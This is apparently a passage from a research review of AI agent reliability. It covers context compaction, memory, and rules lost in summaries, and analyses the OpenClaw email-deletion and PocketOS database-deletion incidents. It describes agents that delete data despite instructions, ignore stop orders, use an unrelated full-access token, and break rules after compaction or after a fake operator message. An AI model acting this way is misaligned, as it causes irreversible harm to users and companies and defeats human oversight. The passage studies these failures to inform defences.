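These experiments measure how agents respond to a fault, not how often faults occur. Kraishan tried to inject one fault into every faulted trial, and Gupta's main tests made roughly one call in six fail. Both chose those rates to get enough faults to study. An agent that misses 41% of altered values may still be reliable if its tools almost never return one, so a risk model would need both the miss rate and the rate at which tools return altered values.

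Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions from public MCP projects. About 71% of the faults they could use were error messages, and 19% were wrong or malformed results. These are shares of reported faults, not failure rates per call. Developers are more likely to report persistent, reproducible problems, and they can't report quiet faults they don't notice, so the true share of quiet faults may be higher.

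The scaffold also affects how many faults an agent encounters. In the MCP-Injector trial, agents in one scaffold encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, while those in the other two encountered 2.3 and 1.8, largely because the first scaffold made more calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of failing, an agent that made two calls per task would encounter a fault in about 2% of tasks, and an agent that made nine would encounter one in about 9%. Adding calls to check results therefore also increases the chance that a tool will fail during a task.

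## Shortened histories and external memory: effects on task success

Extra calls also lengthen the agent's history. Many scaffolds shorten it before the context window is full, because long histories cost more and models use them less well. Some scaffolds provide external memory in the form of notes or records that the agent can reread, kept outside the context window. Either practice can leave the agent with less or worse information than it had before.

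### Five ways to handle one history

Suppose an agent has to find out why an invoicing program produces wrong totals. Its history (invented for illustration) has three steps so far:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tax code is the likeliest cause | Reads the tax file | 400 lines of code |
| 2 | The tax code is correct, so the currency may matter | Runs the tests | 900 lines with three failures, all for invoices in yen |
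| 3 | Yen amounts have no decimals, so the rounding is wrong | Edits the rounding file | "File saved" |

What the model receives at the fourth step depends on the method:

| Method | What the model receives | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize everything | "Fixed the yen rounding. Next, rerun the tests." | The finding that the tax code is correct |
| Replace old outputs with a placeholder | All the reasoning and actions, but only the latest output | The names of the failed tests |
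| Drop the reasoning | The actions and outputs | The reason for ruling out the tax code |
| Save the full history to a file | The summary and the file's location | Any detail it doesn't think to look up |
| Keep a notes file | A shortened history, plus the agent's own notes | Anything it didn't write down |

Scaffolds often combine these methods. Placeholders slow the growth of the history but don't stop it, so a very long task still needs a summary. Placeholders do little harm when the agent can get the output again, for instance by rereading the tax file. Unlike the other methods, a notes file can remain in use after the task ends.

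### Omissions and chance in summaries

The model that writes a summary has to predict what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. The agent had partly confirmed "Tom" and still had to check "Declan" and "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian, so the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. In another case, the agent correctly identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary gave a different name and the agent searched for the wrong man.

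Omissions like the first case made up roughly 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced to summaries. Like a quiet tool fault, an omission produces no error message, but its effects tend to appear quickly. In web research, 97% of these errors first appeared in the agent's next step, and in coding 88% appeared within three steps. Chen and colleagues therefore check each summary against the agent's next steps. Their scaffold lets the agent continue with the full history while another call writes the summary, then compares the two. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points for two open-weight models.

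Chance also affects what a summary contains. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open-weight models summarize the same text ten times. The standard deviation of summary length was 20% to 34% of the average for 4,000-token inputs and 43% to 172% for 96,000-token inputs, where the summaries were also less similar in content. Summaries barely grew with longer histories, so at 96,000 tokens they were only about 3% as long as the original. Two runs of the same configuration can therefore continue from different facts, which adds to the variation between reruns.

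### Placeholders against summaries

Summarizing an agent's older steps is not clearly better than replacing old tool outputs with placeholders, which needs no extra call to a model. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One version replaced all but the ten most recent tool outputs with a short placeholder, which they call observation masking. Another had a model summarize 21 steps at a time and kept the latest ten in full.

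| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summary | Cost per task (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12, $0.55, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51, $0.46, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29, $0.61, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41, $0.18, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56, $0.24, $0.25 |

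Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations. It saves so much because tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent step. The exception was Qwen3-32B with reasoning, whose runs were too short for either method to save much.

Success rates hardly changed in the first four rows. This fits the earlier SWE-agent ablation, in which GPT-4 Turbo did no better with its full history than with old outputs shortened. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks with either method. With summaries, its failure rate rose from 59.6% to 68.6%, a ratio of 1.15. This configuration is an exception to Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that neither method significantly reduces performance, which holds for most of the configurations they tested. Without reasoning, the same model did slightly better with a shortened history.

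Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of a task's cost. On a sample of 50 tasks, masking first and summarizing only long runs cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

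The best setting for masking differed between scaffolds. Keeping ten outputs worked best in SWE-agent but sharply lowered the success rate in OpenHands, where masking matched summaries only after the researchers increased the number to 58. This is likely because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten outputs contain less useful information in OpenHands.

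### Recent models on long tasks

The runs in that comparison were short by current standards. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that can take hours and fill the context window several times. It used the OpenCode scaffold throughout and changed only when and how the scaffold shortened the history.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model. One experiment varied the summarization threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

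Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used so few tokens that the scaffold rarely shortened its history.

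Changing one number in the scaffold's settings lowered this model's score by more than a third. PaperBench gives partial credit, so its scores don't convert into failure rates.

The scaffold summarizes more often when the threshold is lower. At 160,000 tokens, it summarized GPT-5.3-Codex's history about 28 times per run on average, GPT-5.4's 15 times and Opus 4.6's 5 times. But GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more summaries, so the number of summaries can't be the whole explanation. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that developers may have trained long-context models more on continuing from a summary. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Runs in which the agent struggles may also last longer and so need more summaries, which would make summaries look more harmful than they are.

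Another experiment compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. The baseline was a summary by the model itself, and the other four methods each added a step to this or changed who wrote the summary. None was reliably better than the baseline on any benchmark. On PaperBench, some were worse for the two OpenAI models:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the same model | 0.59 | 0.38 |
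| Old tool outputs cleared as well | Little change | Little change |
| Full history also saved to a file | Little change | 0.24 |
| Older reasoning removed before the summary | 0.43 | Little change |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Opus 4.6 scored about the same with every method. Haiku's summaries may have suited it because both models come from Anthropic. Both OpenAI models lost 16 to 20 points with the cheaper summaries, a drop that a developer who tested only Opus 4.6 would have missed.

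Removing reasoning hurt GPT-5.4, as it did other OpenAI models in ARC-AGI-3, but it didn't hurt GPT-5.3-Codex. The result for saved histories is more surprising, since saving a file removes nothing. Perhaps the agent used up its context by rereading old material, but the experiment didn't test this.

Chance could also explain some of these differences. The PaperBench results come from three papers with two runs each, so each score in the table averages about six runs. ProgramBench contributed two programs and PostTrainBench six combinations of model and test. The scores leave out runs that produced no valid submission, which were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench. For the long-context models, the thresholds were only 16% to 38% of the context window, whereas most scaffolds summarize when it is 90% to 95% full. The study therefore shows little about how these models perform when the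 window is nearly full.

These benchmarks may also make shortening the history look safer than it is. The goal stays the same throughout, and the agent's work remains on disk, so the agent can recover much of what a summary omits. It can't recover rules that appeared only in the prompt, which the summaries often dropped. Salle and colleagues contrast these benchmarks with an earlier test of a GPT-5 agent that used summaries. The agent scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of a long text.

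### Notes that last between sessions

Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a folder that remains after a conversation ends. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate test with 100 steps of web search, clearing old results reduced token use by 84%.

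These are the developer's own figures, and the announcement gives no starting score. If 39% is a relative gain, a success rate of 50% would rise to 69.5%, cutting failures by a factor of 1.6. A success rate of 20% would rise to 27.8%, cutting failures by a factor of only 1.1. In either case, most of the improvement came from clearing old results rather than from memory.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested memory independently on tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Some tasks depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. Agents without memory never solved these, because the fact appeared nowhere else. With memory, they solved 55% to 100% of the easiest ones.

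The type of memory mattered most when a fact had changed, for instance when the user first agreed to one refund and later to another. The table shows the range of success rates across the three areas for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Type of memory | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95% to 100% |
| Store of facts, with old values overwritten | 75% to 100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70% to 100% |
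| Fact store combined with search | 50% to 80% |
| Search over earlier sessions | 35% to 70% |

Search did badly because it returned old and new values together, with no sign of which was current. Adding search to the fact store brought back the outdated values that the store had overwritten. Each figure is probably based on only about 20 tasks, but larger tests with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same weakness in search.

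The agent's success also depended on how the fact store picked out facts. When the store used hand-written rules, the agent solved every IT task that required several facts. When it used a language model instead, the model missed some facts and the success rate fell to 40%.

Even when a search of its notes returned the current value of a changed fact, the agent acted on that value in only 30 of 55 cases (an automatic count that is slightly too low). A test that checks only whether a memory system finds the right record would therefore overestimate how much the system helps.

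Mishra and Mishra also deliberately added outdated records. When 30% of the records were outdated, the success rate in customer support fell by 25 percentage points with the combined memory. This was the only loss that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irrelevant records had little effect, as did the harmless notes in the simulated bank.

Deleting doubtful notes can make things worse, because removing a current fact the agent needs does substantially more damage than keeping a stale one, as *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) reports. A filter therefore helps only if it accurately identifies which facts are still valid. This can be hard for a model, because one change may affect several notes. For example, if a user moves to another city, a note about their usual gym is probably out of date too, even if nobody mentions the gym. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues,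 2026) tested such cases with 400 scenarios and found that models often miss these connections and accept outdated assumptions in a user's question.

### How a mistaken note repeats an error

Some agents store general lessons as well as facts. Suppose the invoicing agent wrongly concludes that the yen tests are unreliable and writes "Ignore failures in the yen tests" in its notes. In later sessions, it reads the note, ignores real failures and records the tasks as finished. A model then reviews the session records for useful lessons, finds several apparently successful tasks in which the agent ignored these tests, and writes a new lesson that recommends ignoring them. If someone then deletes the original note, the new lesson remains, and so do the records that could produce another.

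Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their evidence for it is suggestive. In most of the six settings they examined, a lesson was more likely to be associated with lower success if the session it came from had used other lessons associated with lower success. But agents may consult certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern. The paper also doesn't give the number of lessons in each group.

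Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, giving it correct lessons, deliberately wrong lessons or none. It solved 40% of the tasks with correct lessons, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. The gap between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the test is stronger evidence that correct lessons can help than that wrong ones can do immediate harm.

A larger experiment compared agents that stored each lesson for reuse with agents that wrote a lesson for one task and then discarded it. Both groups kept the records of earlier sessions. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time with stored lessons and 54.7% with temporary ones. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next (92.7% and 96.0%).

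The same memory method can help one model and harm another. ExpeL, which keeps a list of rules drawn from earlier sessions, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on the household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 2.5, while Llama-4-Scout's rose by a factor of 1.3.

An average can also hide tasks that an agent fails only because of its memory. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without memory on five benchmarks and found 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged that 52% of these failures came from following an item in memory, and that the item itself was wrong in 20%. In the other memory-related cases, the agent applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation, misused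 it or overlooked a better one.

One wrong lesson said that the household task of examining an object under a lamp was complete once the object was next to the lit lamp. The record of the session that produced the lesson contradicted this, but the agent had only the lesson, so it stopped too early.

In a rerun without added memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Some of the failures that appear after a developer adds memory are therefore due to chance.

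Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to its source record and told the agent to check the record when a lesson was incomplete, came from a failed session or conflicted with another. The average score was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. Among tasks the agent usually solved, failures fell from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with the links. The memory stayed fixed during testing, so the result doesn't show whether these checks would stop an error from spreading as an agent adds new lessons.

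## Rules lost when the history is shortened

A summary can also leave out a rule. Suppose the user of the invoicing agent had begun with "Fix the yen totals, but don't change the test files". After compaction, the agent has only this summary: "Fixed the yen rounding. Next, rerun the tests." It can work out the goal from the edited code and the failing tests. But the instruction about the test files was only in the conversation, so if the tests still fail, the agent may well edit them.

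Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task. An agent can usually continue without a prohibition, but needs it to do the task correctly. A benchmark that scores only the finished work can therefore show no effect from compaction even when the summary omits the agent's rules.

### Three rules on ProgramBench

ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark, has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write original code. The rules appear once, in the first message. The summarization prompt included an instruction to provide constraints "that should persist", but the summaries often left out these rules.

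Claude Sonnet 5 checked which rules each summary still stated. A person who labelled 110 summaries mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the summaries may have lost slightly more rules than its counts show.

About one rule in three was missing after the first compaction. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, the share left after $n$ compactions would be $(2/3)^n$. The last column shows this prediction.

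| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share kept | Share kept at constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 67% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | Under 0.001% |

The prediction is far off by the tenth compaction. A fall from 69% to 36% over nine compactions is a relative loss of only about 7% per compaction, so a single fixed rate doesn't fit the pooled results.

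Differences between models probably explain much of this. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4's and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's. If one model loses 60% of its remaining rules at each compaction and another loses 2%, their average loss is 31% the first time, but about 41% of the rules are left after ten compactions, nearly all of them in the second model. The average loss rate could therefore fall even if each model's rate is constant.

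The mix of runs behind the curve also changes as the number of compactions rises. Only long runs reach a tenth compaction, and the GPT models compacted far more often than Opus 4.6, so GPT runs probably make up more of the later results. This would make the loss look faster than it is for a typical run. A risk model would need a separate curve for each AI model.

### Rules that users give during their work

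Real users add instructions during a session. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents, and found 269 constraints that still applied when the scaffold compacted the history. The next summary kept 81% of them.

Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a button the user wanted, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the broad pattern was the same.

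In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much heavier losses. They studied side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent works without changing its goal, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". When they put a constraint in the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, it survived compaction only 17% of the time on average. Salle and colleagues cite this figure from the same study, under an earlier title, so theirs is not a separate measurement.

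Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the test, while two methods that don't write summaries kept almost none. The chat histories were also artificial. Each joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a compactor could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date.

But losses were also high in real coding histories. Wang and colleagues found 126 constraints in GitHub issues that agents had worked on, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Most of the compactors they tested were fairly small open-weight models, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. In addition, more than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, the kind that survives best. These differences may explain why most constraints survived in the SWE-chat study but were lost in Wang's.

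With 10,000 tokens of tool use in the history, the best methods kept about 90% of the constraints. This share fell as the history grew, because the summaries stayed roughly the same length and had to leave out more.

### Forbidden requests after a summary

A missing rule does no harm unless the agent has a reason to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents in scenarios that gave them one. Each scenario gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing outside addresses, then a stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule if carried out. Software checked the agent's tool call without executing it.

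Seven models attempted nine such tasks three times each. With the full history, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen's edits to the summaries provide the most direct evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back. It also obeyed the rule in a long history that hadn't been compacted, so length alone doesn't explain the violations.

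Another test used one model to write the summary and another to act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. An agent's compliance can therefore depend on which model writes its summaries, and a developer might change that model just to save money.

Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but the increase was only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Safety tests that use only obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the effect.

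Every scenario ended with a forbidden request, and the summaries had a tight word limit, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

### How often a lost rule becomes a broken rule

The chance that an agent breaks a rule after compaction depends on whether the summary keeps the rule and on what the agent does in each case:

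$$P(\text{broken}) = P(\text{lost}) \times P(\text{broken} \mid \text{lost}) + P(\text{kept}) \times P(\text{broken} \mid \text{kept})$$

All of these numbers come from an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08, or about 0.30.

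The other experiments show how much the middle term can vary:

| Setting | Broken when the summary kept the rule | Broken when the summary lost the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, internet rule (Salle and colleagues) | 3 of 351 (0.9%) | 23 of 1,309 (1.8%) |
| Real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 26 of 137 (19%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
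| Forbidden requests (Chen) | 0 of 18 (0%) | 40% of 63 |

Each ProgramBench case runs from one compaction to the next, or to the end of the run. In runs with no earlier violations, agents never broke either of the other two rules after a compaction. Over all three rules, the rates are 0.6% and 0.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The difference in the real coding sessions could also easily be chance (p = 0.28), and half of the constraints lost in those sessions never became relevant again.

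Agents that had lost a rule broke it far more often when the next message prompted them to. Chen's agents were asked directly for the forbidden action, and Wang's were told to "continue", which they could take as permission. By contrast, an agent on ProgramBench could keep writing code without using the internet.

The timing of violations on ProgramBench also differed by model. Opus 4.6 broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with a violation, but the two GPT models did so in only 1 of 21. Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, which their counts support only for Opus 4.6. In 15 of the 21 GPT runs, the latest summary had dropped the rule that was broken. These models' summaries dropped most rules anyway, so the timing doesn't show that the loss caused the violation.

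A summary can also misstate the task. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary dropped the rule and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The new description of the task may explain some of the remaining 13. The agents had deleted nothing before compaction, but that was at an earlier stage of the same sessions, before the message to continue. This makes it a weaker control than Chen's, which used the same request with and without compaction.

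### The OpenClaw email case

The inbox experiment imitates an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old messages from other accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails.

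The deletions themselves are well documented. Willison (2026) reproduces the user's posts and describes a screenshot of her conversation with the agent, in which it runs commands to trash old messages while she tells it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. She then ended the processes on the computer itself.

Accounts of the damage differ. The agent wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, in a reply quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened.

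Yue attributed the deletions to compaction. She wrote that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she also mentioned another possible cause. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

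OpenClaw's summary would help settle the question, but the screenshot shows only commands and messages. The agent's later reply, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", is poor evidence against Yue's explanation, because she had just reminded it of the rule. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that her explanation is plausible. They used OpenClaw's own summarization prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints, and the rule still disappeared in three-quarters of the sessions. But they tested one model on a simulated inbox, so their experiment can't establish what happened in Yue's.

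Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. By her account, she sent the orders to stop after it had already lost the original instruction. Either those orders didn't reach the model in time or the model didn't act on them, and a better summary wouldn't have fixed either problem.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking for better summaries helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, the two models they tested still kept fewer than 40% of the constraints in the chat histories. Users can make a rule more likely to be kept by repeating it or marking it as important. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 38% of the constraints in tool-use histories when they were labeled "This is an important constraint", up from 24% without the label.

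Extracting the rules separately works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message, copy any rules into a list and attach the list to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, while ordinary compaction kept 1% to 12%. The agents' compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%, which makes the low starting figure less meaningful. An extractor that reads only user messages will miss rules in company documents or tool results.

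If someone has already identified the rules, the scaffold can pin them by reinserting their exact text after every compaction. Chen found that pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules and 90% with the original history. Pinning may be less reliable elsewhere, as agents in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails even when the rule was restated. In Chen's tests, a fake operator message withdrawing the pinned rules led to violations in 17% of runs.

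Scaffolds can get a similar benefit by keeping part of the history unchanged. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold kept intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. Saving a rule to memory, as Yue's agent said it did afterwards, therefore helps only if the scaffold reloads the rule after each compaction. Replacing old tool outputs with placeholders, as Lindenbauer and colleagues did, also keeps the original instructions in the context, at least until the whole history has to be summarized.

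All of these remedies depend on the model obeying a rule it can see. A scaffold can instead enforce some rules in code. For example, it could refuse every call to the email tool's delete command until the user presses a button to approve it. This would work even if the summary had lost the rule, regardless of which model wrote the summary. Chen's comparison of defenses doesn't include such a check, so its benefit here is inferred from how it works rather than measured.

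Code can enforce only rules that software can test. On ProgramBench, code could block internet access but would struggle to judge whether a program is original. "Don't touch the test files" is easy to enforce, while "ask me before any large change" requires someone to define "large". The scaffold also has to block every way of taking the forbidden action. Yue's agent deleted emails from the command line, so a check on a separate email tool would not have stopped it unless the agent's permissions also blocked deletion by command.

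## The PocketOS deletion and the effect of permission scope

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says he had no idea that a token his agent could access could be used to delete the database, whereas Yue had knowingly given her agent access to her inbox.

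### The deletion and the recovery

Most details about the agent come from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X about 30 hours after the deletion. By his account, the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion required a token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave access to everything else in the account.

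The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion also removed its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

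Railway confirmed the central facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which reproduces the same request. Railway could check the request and the token's scope in its own records, but not the agent's task or how the agent found the token, so those details still depend on Crane's account.

The data was restored within days. In a post dated 27 April, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, Crane reports that Railway had recovered it, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again.

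Some reports differ from Crane's account. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday. Crane's post and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both give 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane's 30 hours was the time between the deletion and his post, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. Anyone who used the OECD entry to estimate the severity of agent failures would count a temporary loss as permanent.

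### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution because some details of the incident come from the chatbot.

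That caution is justified because the model wrote its explanation after the event, in answer to a question that already implied a mistake. The request it sent is consistent with a wrong guess about staging, but also with other explanations. A full log of the run would be better evidence, but Crane's post contains only the final command and the agent's reply.

Crane treats the reply as proof that the agent broke its safety rules. However, the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, and a request to a cloud provider is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted it to cover the database too. The agent could still quote the rule afterwards, so its instructions don't seem to have been lost from the conversation history.

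### Four conditions for the loss

The loss required four things to go wrong together:

| Condition | What happened at PocketOS | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | The agent apparently took a production volume for a staging one | Looking up the volume, or asking the user |
| Available token | A token for the whole account was in a file the agent could read | A token limited to staging, or none on the machine |
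| No confirmation | The interface deleted the volume at once | A delay, or approval by a person |
| Shared backups | The backups disappeared with the volume | A copy that the same token could not delete |

Only the first of these is an error by the model. Crane and Railway disagree about parts of the other three.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including single-project tokens that users can restrict to one environment, but conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, probably including those of its live service, and Abdelwahab listed no token that can only change domains, so a production token for that job might still have been able to delete the production volume.

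The two accounts agree on confirmation. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee told that customer in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was permanent.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. A reply in Subham's undated thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, describes such deletions as immediate and permanent, but it may date from before the change.

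Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Either way, Crane could not reach any of the backups that weekend.

Whether data can be recovered also depends on how it was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a database command asked Railway for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that this was a very different case, because the safeguard that saved PocketOS's data covers deleted volumes. An agent that had emptied the database's tables but left the volume in place might therefore have done more lasting damage.

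Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar errors in cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A third agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and a fourth tried to alter the structure of a production database.

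### Blast radius and expected loss

An agent's blast radius, the most damage that one wrong action can do, depends on what the agent can reach in practice, which may be more than anyone meant to allow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this the agent's effective authority and defines it as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. By that definition, PocketOS's agent had the authority to delete the production database once it could read the file containing the token.

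Their example is a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. A common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A narrower token would suit this task but not the next, which might be to fix code.

Agents in test environments can also affect more systems than the designers expect. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

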